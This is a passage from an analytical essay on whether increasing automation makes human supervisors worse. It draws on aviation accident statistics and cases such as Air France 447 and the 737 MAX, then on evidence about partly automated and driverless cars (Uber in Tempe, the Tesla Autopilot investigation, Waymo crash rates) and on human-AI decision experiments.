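In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026), the manufacturer divides Western-built jets into four generations, each more automated than the last:

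| Generation | Main additions | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft lost per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with built-in flight limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

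The rates are ten-year averages. They run to 2025 for the two newer generations and to the last period in which the jets made more than a million flights a year for the older ones. *Fly-by-wire* means the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the aircraft's control surfaces. The computers can stop a pilot from flying too slowly or banking too steeply.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) has similar results for a shorter period. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. The number of fatal accidents fell by about half, even though departures rose by 22%.

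A single year can differ from the overall trend. In 2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, mainly because of two accidents. One of them, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 shortly after take-off, killed 241 people on board. Airbus and Boeing left this crash out of their statistics because investigators had not yet established the cause, so their rates make 2025 look safer than it was.

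### How much credit does automation deserve?

Engines also became more reliable as automation improved, and in the 1980s airlines began to train crews to share work and question each other's decisions. Airbus gives regulation, training and safety culture much of the credit for improved safety.

Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same ten years removes some of this difficulty, because crews of both had modern training and air traffic control. Fourth-generation jets still had about one-third the fatal accident rate of third-generation jets. But the two generations differ in more than their automation. Two of the third-generation aircraft lost in 2025 were cargo planes more than 30 years old, and one of them crashed after an engine came off its wing. Airbus also classifies the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as third-generation. Airbus has a commercial interest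 in the comparison, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Particular kinds of accident provide better evidence. Fatal accidents in which the crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. Over the past 20 years, the share of flights with both a navigation computer and a terrain warning system rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of these accidents fell by 94%. The equipment probably contributed substantially to this fall.

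Fatal losses of control in flight are 91% rarer in fourth-generation jets than in third-generation ones, and the fourth generation had none in the past decade. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* records no loss-of-control accidents across the industry in 2025.

Some of aviation's largest gains came from systems that monitor or correct the pilot, such as terrain warnings and flight limits, so the figures above don't show that pilots are good at supervising machines. An essay on Macroresilience quotes David Jenkins's remark that "computers make great monitors for people", whereas people monitor computers badly. The navigation computer, by contrast, took over work that pilots used to do and left them to check it.

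### Air France 447

The most studied case of a crew failing to take over from automation is the loss of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders, which searchers found on the seabed almost two years later.

At about two in the morning on 1 June 2009, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots flew the aircraft through a region of tropical storms. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547.

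At 2:10:05, ice crystals began to block the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three, each with its own computer, so that two correct readings could override a faulty one, but ice affected all three probes within seconds. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle.

The flight controls also changed mode. In *normal law*, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Without reliable airspeed, the controls switched to *alternate law*, which warns of a stall but doesn't prevent one.

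The pilot at the controls said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The nose came down somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. By then the airspeed on the left-hand display was correct again, after 29 seconds of false readings.

The stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:51 it started again and continued for 54 seconds. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but the pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

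The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Almost immediately the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The sensors that measure the wings' angle to the oncoming air need enough airflow to work, so the aircraft's designers had made the software ignore them whenever measured airspeed was below 60 knots. This was meant to prevent false alarms, but in this case it silenced a valid warning. About half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The airspeed readings became valid again, and the warning came back.

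A pilot could easily conclude from this that pushing down had caused the problem. But the feedback wasn't consistently backwards. The warning restarted ten times, and the BEA matched two of those to moments when the pilot pulled up. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. The recording ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

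The original failure was fairly mild. When the BEA simulated the first minute without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes "inappropriate control inputs" as one of the causes.

The automation also made the problem hard to understand. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without naming the readings as the cause. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and at important moments it directed the pilot to raise the nose. Norman had complained of this kind of poor feedback in 1989. Mumaw says a cockpit should show its crew, among other things, whether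 data are valid.

The BEA also criticised the pilots' training. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but the exercise took place just after a simulated take-off and set off no alarms. They had practised stalls at low altitude, and knew that a warning was coming. Airline pilots had almost no chance to fly by hand at cruising altitude, and training did not make up for this. The co-pilots had probably never learned to fly by hand at that altitude, so they may not have lost the skill to automation.

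### The crews who got away with it

We can't tell from one crash how often crews fail, so the BEA studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, but every crew kept the aircraft within its limits. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents.

All 13 crews survived, but none appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not recognise the problem. Stall warnings sounded on nine flights, and almost all the crews who heard one were surprised by it and thought it irrelevant. The crews mostly held the aircraft steady until the airspeed readings recovered, which usually takes a minute or two. Since an A330 in this situation stays fairly level by itself, a crew could survive without understanding what had gone wrong.

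Adding Flight 447 to these 13 flights gives one crash in 14 failures, a miss rate of 7%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 34%. But more flights than these ended safely. Air France's pilots reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and after the crash the airline found six more in its recorded flight data. Nine of the BEA's 13 cases came from other airlines, and in 2003 both pilots of a Brazilian flight pulled up and then recovered. That makes at least 25 safe flights and one crash, a miss rate of about 4%. The true rate is probably lower still, because some safe flights were never reported.

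This is better than the story of Flight 447 alone suggests, although a 4% chance of losing an airliner is still alarming. To judge whether automation had made crews worse, we would need to know how crews who regularly flew by hand at high altitude coped with the same failure.

Air France's figures also show how easily failures that crews repair go uncounted. Its pilots had filed no safety report on six of the 15 incidents, and the airline found them only because it went looking after a disaster. Investigators ordinarily study accidents, and crews failed to recover in all of those, because a failure that the crew repairs doesn't become an accident.

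Saves by machines are just as hard to count. Boeing's list of 36 accidents in 2025 includes two flights on which pilots responded to a collision-avoidance alert and someone was seriously injured. Both flights may have avoided a collision, but they count as accidents, and they would not be on the list if nobody had been hurt. Boeing says it is now putting more resources into studying flights that end safely.

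Accident records leave out errors that were corrected in time, which could bias the record in either direction. If crews correct the automation several times a week, accident reports make pilots look worse than they are. The low accident rate could also make pilots look better than they are, because flight limits and warnings may be correcting the crews' errors.

### The 737 MAX, Asiana 214 and Qantas 32

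The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on bad data, whereas the automation on Flight 447 handed over control because its data were bad. Boeing had added MCAS partly to prevent stalls, but a faulty sensor reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. This happened on three flights. One landed, but Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

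Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that pilots could override MCAS but that Boeing had not explained it to them well. When Boeing assessed the danger of a malfunction, it assumed pilots would respond in certain ways, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the pilots on all three flights had responded differently.

Boeing had assumed too low a miss rate (m in p × m), which made the failure look less dangerous than it was. Complacency and lost practice don't explain the higher actual rate very well, because the crews barely knew about the software and had little chance to practise dealing with it.

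By contrast, no part had failed on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, before it crashed in San Francisco in July 2013. The pilots believed that the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed, but it had entered a mode that did not do so. The aircraft slowed, hit a sea wall short of the runway and broke apart, and three passengers died. The same US safety board found that the crew had managed the approach badly and had not monitored the airspeed closely enough. It also blamed the complexity of the automatic systems and the way Boeing and the airline had explained them. The case fits Norman's argument because a clearer display might have prevented the crash, although a pilot in the habit of checking the speed might also have prevented it.

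Qantas Flight 32 shows that a crew can cope with far more damage than Flight 447 suffered. In November 2010, one of the Airbus A380's four engines exploded shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged several other systems. Macroresilience quotes an account in which the crew faced 54 warnings and error messages and worked through nearly 60 checklists before landing safely. Two extra pilots were in the cockpit for a training exercise.

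The A380's crew also had more time. Their damaged aircraft could stay in the air while they sorted through the warnings, whereas the co-pilots of Flight 447 had 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. An explosion is also easier to recognise than a false airspeed reading. So we can't say how much of the difference was due to the extra pilots or to the captain's skill.

### Faults that wait for each other

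Aircraft designers protect against single failures by installing backup parts and systems. A broken part may then cause no trouble, so faults can accumulate unseen, as Reason observed. The engineer Jens Rasmussen called this problem the *fallacy of defence in depth*.

Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two sensors, and each fails on average once in 10,000 flight hours. If mechanics replace a failed sensor after the ten-hour flight on which it fails, the chance that the other one fails first is about 0.1%. If they leave it for 2,000 hours, the chance is 18%. The aircraft flies equally well in both cases until the second sensor fails.

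This is roughly what happened on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, which flew with a dead acceleration sensor until a second one failed. According to the account that Macroresilience quotes, testing had missed the software fault that let the system use the dead sensor's readings again, because the designers had never considered such a combination of events. The crew also saved this flight, returning to the airport.

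The psychologist Gary Klein says that backups make the eventual emergency harder for the crew, who have to understand the backups as well as the accident. On Flight 124, the sensor unit that was meant to make errors less likely caused one.

This doesn't mean that backups make flying more dangerous overall. Without them, a single broken sensor could have caused the emergency on Flight 124 much earlier. But backups make failures less frequent and more unusual, so a crew's experience of ordinary faults is less useful when a failure gets past them. Backups also protect poorly against a cause that affects them all, such as the ice that blocked all three probes on Flight 447.

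### Who should have the last word?

Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus's *hard limits*, which prevent manoeuvres that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control, with Boeing's *soft limits*, which pilots can override.

Some pilots asked Airbus for a button that would turn off the limits. As Macroresilience reports, Airbus replied that it would have to train pilots to use the button and had no data to base the training on. It also argued that consistent limits make its models feel similar to fly, which builds pilots' confidence. A pilot doesn't need a test pilot's skill to stay within the limits.

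Hard limits depend on sensors. When the sensors fail, the pilot can lose both the protection and the information needed to fly without it. After the loss of Flight 447, a flight instructor said that none of US Airways' 17 A330s had ever been in alternate law, the condition in which the aircraft can stall. If that was typical, most A330 pilots had never flown in alternate law, and long experience had taught them that their aircraft could not stall. The BEA thought that the pilot at the controls might have believed this too and therefore distrusted the stall warning.

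Another weakness lies mainly in the controls. An Airbus pilot steers with a small stick beside the seat, and the BEA noted that the other pilot cannot easily see its movements. The more experienced co-pilot may not have realised how persistently the other co-pilot was pulling up.

Soft limits have the opposite weakness, since a pilot can exceed them by mistake. A design philosophy also helps only if the manufacturer follows it, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that with MCAS, Boeing may have broken its own rule that designs should fit pilots' training and past experience.

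Accident rates don't show a clear winner. Boeing gives separate figures for two families of similar size that airlines use for similar routes:

| Aircraft family | Fatal losses of an aircraft per million departures | All losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, older versions | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Boeing 737-600 to 737-900 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Unlike the A320, these 737s have no hard limits or fly-by-wire controls, and Airbus classes them as third-generation aircraft. The fatal rates are based on only 14 and 11 crashes, but if the A320 were three times as safe, the difference would probably be visible. The comparison is slightly biased against the A320 because it entered service about nine years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the gap between the third and fourth generations comes from other aircraft in the third, or from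 how and where airlines fly them.

### Flying by hand and flying with fewer pilots

Regulators have long worried about how pilots handle failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry warned that aircraft and procedures needed to tolerate wrong human responses after a failure. In January 2013, the FAA reported an increase in manual-handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. After the Asiana crash later that year, investigators gave the airline similar advice.

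The FAA's warning supports the idea that automation weakens manual skills and fits the mixed results from experiments on pilots' skill retention. But accidents became rarer during the same period. Errors in manual flying can increase while accidents decrease, either because pilots fly by hand less or because other safeguards catch the errors.

Manufacturers and airlines have considered reducing the crew of large airliners, which need at least two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) investigated whether modern automation could change that. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under *single-pilot operations*, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

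*eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks for EASA. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, an equal level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". EASA put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, so this conclusion doesn't mean that anyone has shown flying with one pilot to be more dangerous.

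The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has paused work on new rules for single-pilot operations until cockpits improve. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, cockpits would need systems to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. Several of these systems would do what a second pilot does now.

Two pilots, like a person and an AI, gain less from working together if they tend to make the same mistakes. The mistakes on Flight 447 were not independent. Both co-pilots had similar training and faced the same confusing displays, and the captain, who arrived later, was confused too. But the second pilot did notice the climb, which a pilot flying alone might have missed. The autopilot also disconnected during cruise, when extended minimum-crew operations would leave one pilot at the controls.

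### Which of the three claims does this support?

Aviation gives little support to the claim that total losses rise as automation improves. Accident rates fell with each generation of aircraft, and they continued to fall after jets were already highly automated. The ten-year averages could hide a rise in accidents that lasted two or three years after airlines introduced a new aircraft, but they would show one large enough to reverse the long-term trend. Losses might have fallen further if pilots had flown by hand more often.

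The claim that people handle failures worse has better support, but mostly for particular kinds of failure. Flight 447's crew had almost no experience of the task they had to take over from the automation, and crews who survived the same problem often misunderstood it. The evidence would be stronger if it included similar crews from less automated aircraft.

The average fatal crash has not become deadlier. By Boeing's count, fatal accidents killed an average of 48 people on board from 1959 to 2015 and 36 from 2016 to 2025, or 42 if the Air India crash is added. These averages are an imperfect guide to the worst accidents, partly because they include cargo flights with only a few people on board.

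The 737 MAX is a better reason for concern. Its two crashes account for 31% of the 1,115 deaths on board in Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025, or 26% if we add the Air India crash. The two crashes shared a cause, software that Boeing had installed on hundreds of aircraft. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash. Unlike a pilot's bad habit, which endangers that pilot's flights, a fault in shared software can bring down one aircraft after another until somebody finds it.

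## What happened when cars were partly automated?

Airline pilots train for years before they supervise an autopilot, but people who buy a car that steers itself usually get no special training, and they may have only seconds to respond when it makes a mistake. Partly automated cars and driverless cars also now use the same streets, which allows a comparison that aviation doesn't.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the usual levels of automation in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, watch the road under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car asks. At Level 4, the car does all the driving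 within set limits, such as a particular city, and needs no driver. Companies often test Level 4 cars with a paid safety driver, whose job is much like that of a Level 2 driver.

### How drivers get used to the system

In a trial that Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, ten volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. At first they seemed about as engaged with the system on as off. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to do things like use a phone or take both hands off the wheel. Ten people are too few to measure the change precisely, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But unlike most laboratory experiments on complacency, the trial lasted long enough to show a habit forming.

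Drivers who look away can still take over if they have enough time. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers and found that people took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less time if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

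Average takeover times ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20 across experimental conditions. The longest times don't necessarily mean that people couldn't respond faster. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over without any urgency, and some took about 25 seconds, presumably because they had no need to hurry.

Real emergencies may also be harder than these experiments because researchers usually sound an alarm when they want the driver to take over, whereas a Level 2 car can't warn the driver about an obstacle it hasn't detected. The driver has to notice the obstacle first and, after taking the wheel, still has to avoid it.

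### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was walking into the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

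The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if the car could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the safety driver to act instead. The driver had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

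The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Its managers could watch recordings of their drivers but rarely did. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

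This was a clear case of complacency, even though the car was far from reliable. The *New York Times* reported that Uber was struggling at the time to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions. In Arbital's account, a car that unreliable should have kept its driver alert. But most interventions don't prevent a crash, so the driver may still have seen few dangerous errors. A driver who already misses many errors also has less room to get worse, which makes a valley less likely.

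### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, relied on ordinary car owners to watch the road, much as safety drivers are paid to do. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path in Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Alam and colleagues attribute the crash to the system's limited ability to detect hazards and to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot.

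The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In 2022 it expanded the investigation to examine whether the system was "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision", in the words of its notice.

IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the investigators looked at 956 crashes. They set aside more than half, for reasons such as too little data, Autopilot not being in use or someone else being at fault. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The investigators could establish how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. Five seconds is almost twice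 the average takeover time in experiments.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Tesla's Autopilot and what it could do. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 that covered every model with any version of Autopilot, and the remedy was a software update with more warnings. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough*, Tesla then reported 20 crashes that had apparently happened after the update, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

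The investigation is good evidence that supervision often failed, but it can't show whether Autopilot increased the total number of crashes. We would also need to know how far people drove with Autopilot and how often they would have crashed on the same trips without it.

Figures for Tesla's newer supervised system, FSD (Supervised), seem to show a large benefit. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, compared with 0.23 million for the benchmark. But it notes that companies generally compare their systems with average human driving rather than with similar cars and drivers. Many cars on the road are older than those with this system, and drivers can choose not to use it where the road looks difficult. The figure also describes the car and driver together, so the car might have made many mistakes that its drivers corrected.

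### Do partly automated cars crash less?

IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have made fairer comparisons between versions of the same car models. The main difficulty is that cars with partial automation usually also have crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. These features monitor for danger and act only when they detect it, so the person still does the driving.

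In insurance claims data from the Highway Loss Data Institute (IIHS, 2024), Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no additional benefit. BMW and Mini vehicles with the same crash-avoidance features had 13% fewer such claims, and 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation again made no significant further difference.

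An earlier, more optimistic HLDI bulletin described early evidence that Nissan's system was preventing crashes. But insurance claims are an imprecise measure, because many come from minor collisions at low speed, where people rarely use partial automation.

In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), IIHS's Jessica Cicchino therefore used police records from 17 states to study the types of crash that the systems ought to prevent. The benefit of Nissan's system initially looks substantial. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes per mile. The reduction was 54% for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist.

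But the cars with ProPILOT Assist had the same advantage on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it. They were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. So differences in the cars or their buyers probably explain much of the apparent benefit. For BMWs, Cicchino could compare only crashes in which a car left its lane, and found no significant effect of partial automation.

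Neither study found that partial automation made these cars crash more, but neither could rule out a moderate increase, because nobody knew whether the system was on when a car crashed. If people used it for a tenth of their miles and crashed twice as often while it was on, their total crash rate would rise by only 10%, and better headlights could hide that increase. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may perform differently.

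The benefit of crash-avoidance features is much clearer than that of partial automation, as it was for terrain warnings in aircraft. Uber's test car relied on a person to monitor the automated driving system, and Uber had switched off the crash-avoidance system that could have served as a backup to both.

### Cars without a driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has published far more information about its driverless mileage than any other company. This makes it possible to calculate its crash rate. It is less clear which human crash rate would be the fairest comparison, because companies have had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

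Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes that might have met that standard, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which travelled about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Excluding motorways, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but this was based on two crashes.

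Waymo's employees have published their own comparisons in scientific journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since updated the results using similar methods:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
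|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The two reductions are almost the same, but they are calculated from different injury rates. Waymo counts every reported injury, including those in crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. For human drivers, it adds an estimate of injury crashes that people didn't report to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments make its human injury rate for San Francisco more than five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used.

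Comparing Waymo's higher count for its own cars with the lower human rate from Teoh and colleagues is a deliberately harsh test. It still shows a reduction of 55% overall, and of at least 47% in each of the four cities that both analyses cover. Waymo's cars therefore have an advantage under either benchmark, though its size depends heavily on which one is used.

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Among the crashes compared in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. But empty cars don't explain why Waymo's cars have fewer crashes. Waymo also reports 82% fewer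 crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and airbags in its own cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

There is no sign in Teoh and colleagues' data that Waymo's cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead by braking so abruptly that vehicles behind hit them. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

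TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) raises the same objection as Goodall, that the average human driver is a low standard. But a sober, attentive person who crashed half as often as the average driver would still have about 2 crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 1.28. The objection also matters less when estimating the effect on a whole city, because some of the drivers robotaxis replace are drunk or distracted.

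### Other companies and safety drivers

These results may not apply to other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that a person might have reported to the police, but had no comparable mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Zoox had 10 such crashes, with or without a safety driver, and also published no usable mileage. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so Waymo may well be safer than the typical operator.

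Jang compared rear-end crashes above a certain severity and found that these companies' driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Without Waymo, the driverless ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be closer to one to two.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) gives crash counts but no mileage, so it can't show whether the same car crashes more or less often with a safety driver in it. Crashes without a safety driver rose from 5% of the light-vehicle total in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025, mostly because these cars now drive much more without one.

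In Espeland's counts of sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction, driverless cars hit the other vehicle in 8 of 242 cases. Test cars did so in 8 of 24 cases when a safety driver had deliberately taken over from the automation. The safety drivers may have steered badly because they had so little time. But they may also have taken over mainly when the car was already about to hit something, and the data don't include takeovers that prevented a crash.

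### Why deaths take so long to measure

Serious failures matter most to the argument about fragility, but they are also the hardest to measure. Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives N miles without a death is e^(−rN). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below r, a fleet with no deaths has to drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

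N = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would require 214 to 272 million miles.

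Waymo's total has reached this range, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. If we count such deaths regardless of blame, a fleet with one death needs 435 million miles to show a rate below 1.09, and a fleet with two needs 578 million.

The national rate is also not an ideal benchmark for city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes on average over their 50 million miles. They were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

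Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it thinks its cars haven't driven enough miles. By June 2026, they had been in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Deaths have probably fallen too, unless the cars have a rare but unusually deadly kind of failure.

Software updates make this harder to establish. The 271 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software, and a new version could introduce a fault. Waymo tests each version before release, but no company could drive hundreds of millions of miles with every update first.

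### Was there a valley on the road?

Drivers sometimes supervise partly automated cars badly. The Autopilot investigation found many drivers who failed to respond to visible hazards, and drivers in the Volvo trial became less engaged within a month. But overall harm doesn't seem to be higher than with manual driving. The best comparisons suggest that partial automation itself has made little difference, while the emergency braking sold with it has prevented many crashes.

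This doesn't rule out a valley. Suppose a car makes one error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash unless the driver stepped in, and the driver misses 1% of these errors. The car then crashes once per million miles. After an upgrade, it makes such an error only once every 100,000 miles, but the driver now misses 40% of them, so it crashes four times per million miles. The crash rate has quadrupled, yet it is still about the same as the human rate of 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found.

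To detect such a valley, researchers would have to count the errors that drivers caught and missed in successive versions of the same system. Neither the insurance studies nor the Autopilot investigation did this. Tesla's supervised system would be a good subject because its software keeps changing while its owners are still responsible for watching it.

Waymo's cars are past any valley in the places where they operate, at least for crashes and injuries. They have no supervisor on board, so any error that other road users can't avoid may become a crash, yet they crash much less often than human drivers. Passengers can stop paying attention without making the ride more dangerous, as in Arbital's perfect car. The car can request help from a remote worker in confusing situations, but nobody has to grab the wheel in time to prevent a crash.

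Waymo developed driverless cars without asking its customers to supervise imperfect ones, which is the approach that people who want to skip partial automation recommend. Safety drivers supervised the cars during testing. Waymo's success is therefore little evidence of what would happen if millions of owners supervised cars that were almost as reliable.

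## Do people decide better when the AI they work with improves?

In most offices and hospitals, AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such pairs, and many of these experiments also measured how well the person and the AI did alone. Those comparisons can show what the person adds, unlike crash statistics for partly automated cars.

### Worse than the better partner

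*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Because the experiments used different scales, each result was converted to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples.

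People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on average than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the human-AI pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on average than whichever partner did better alone.

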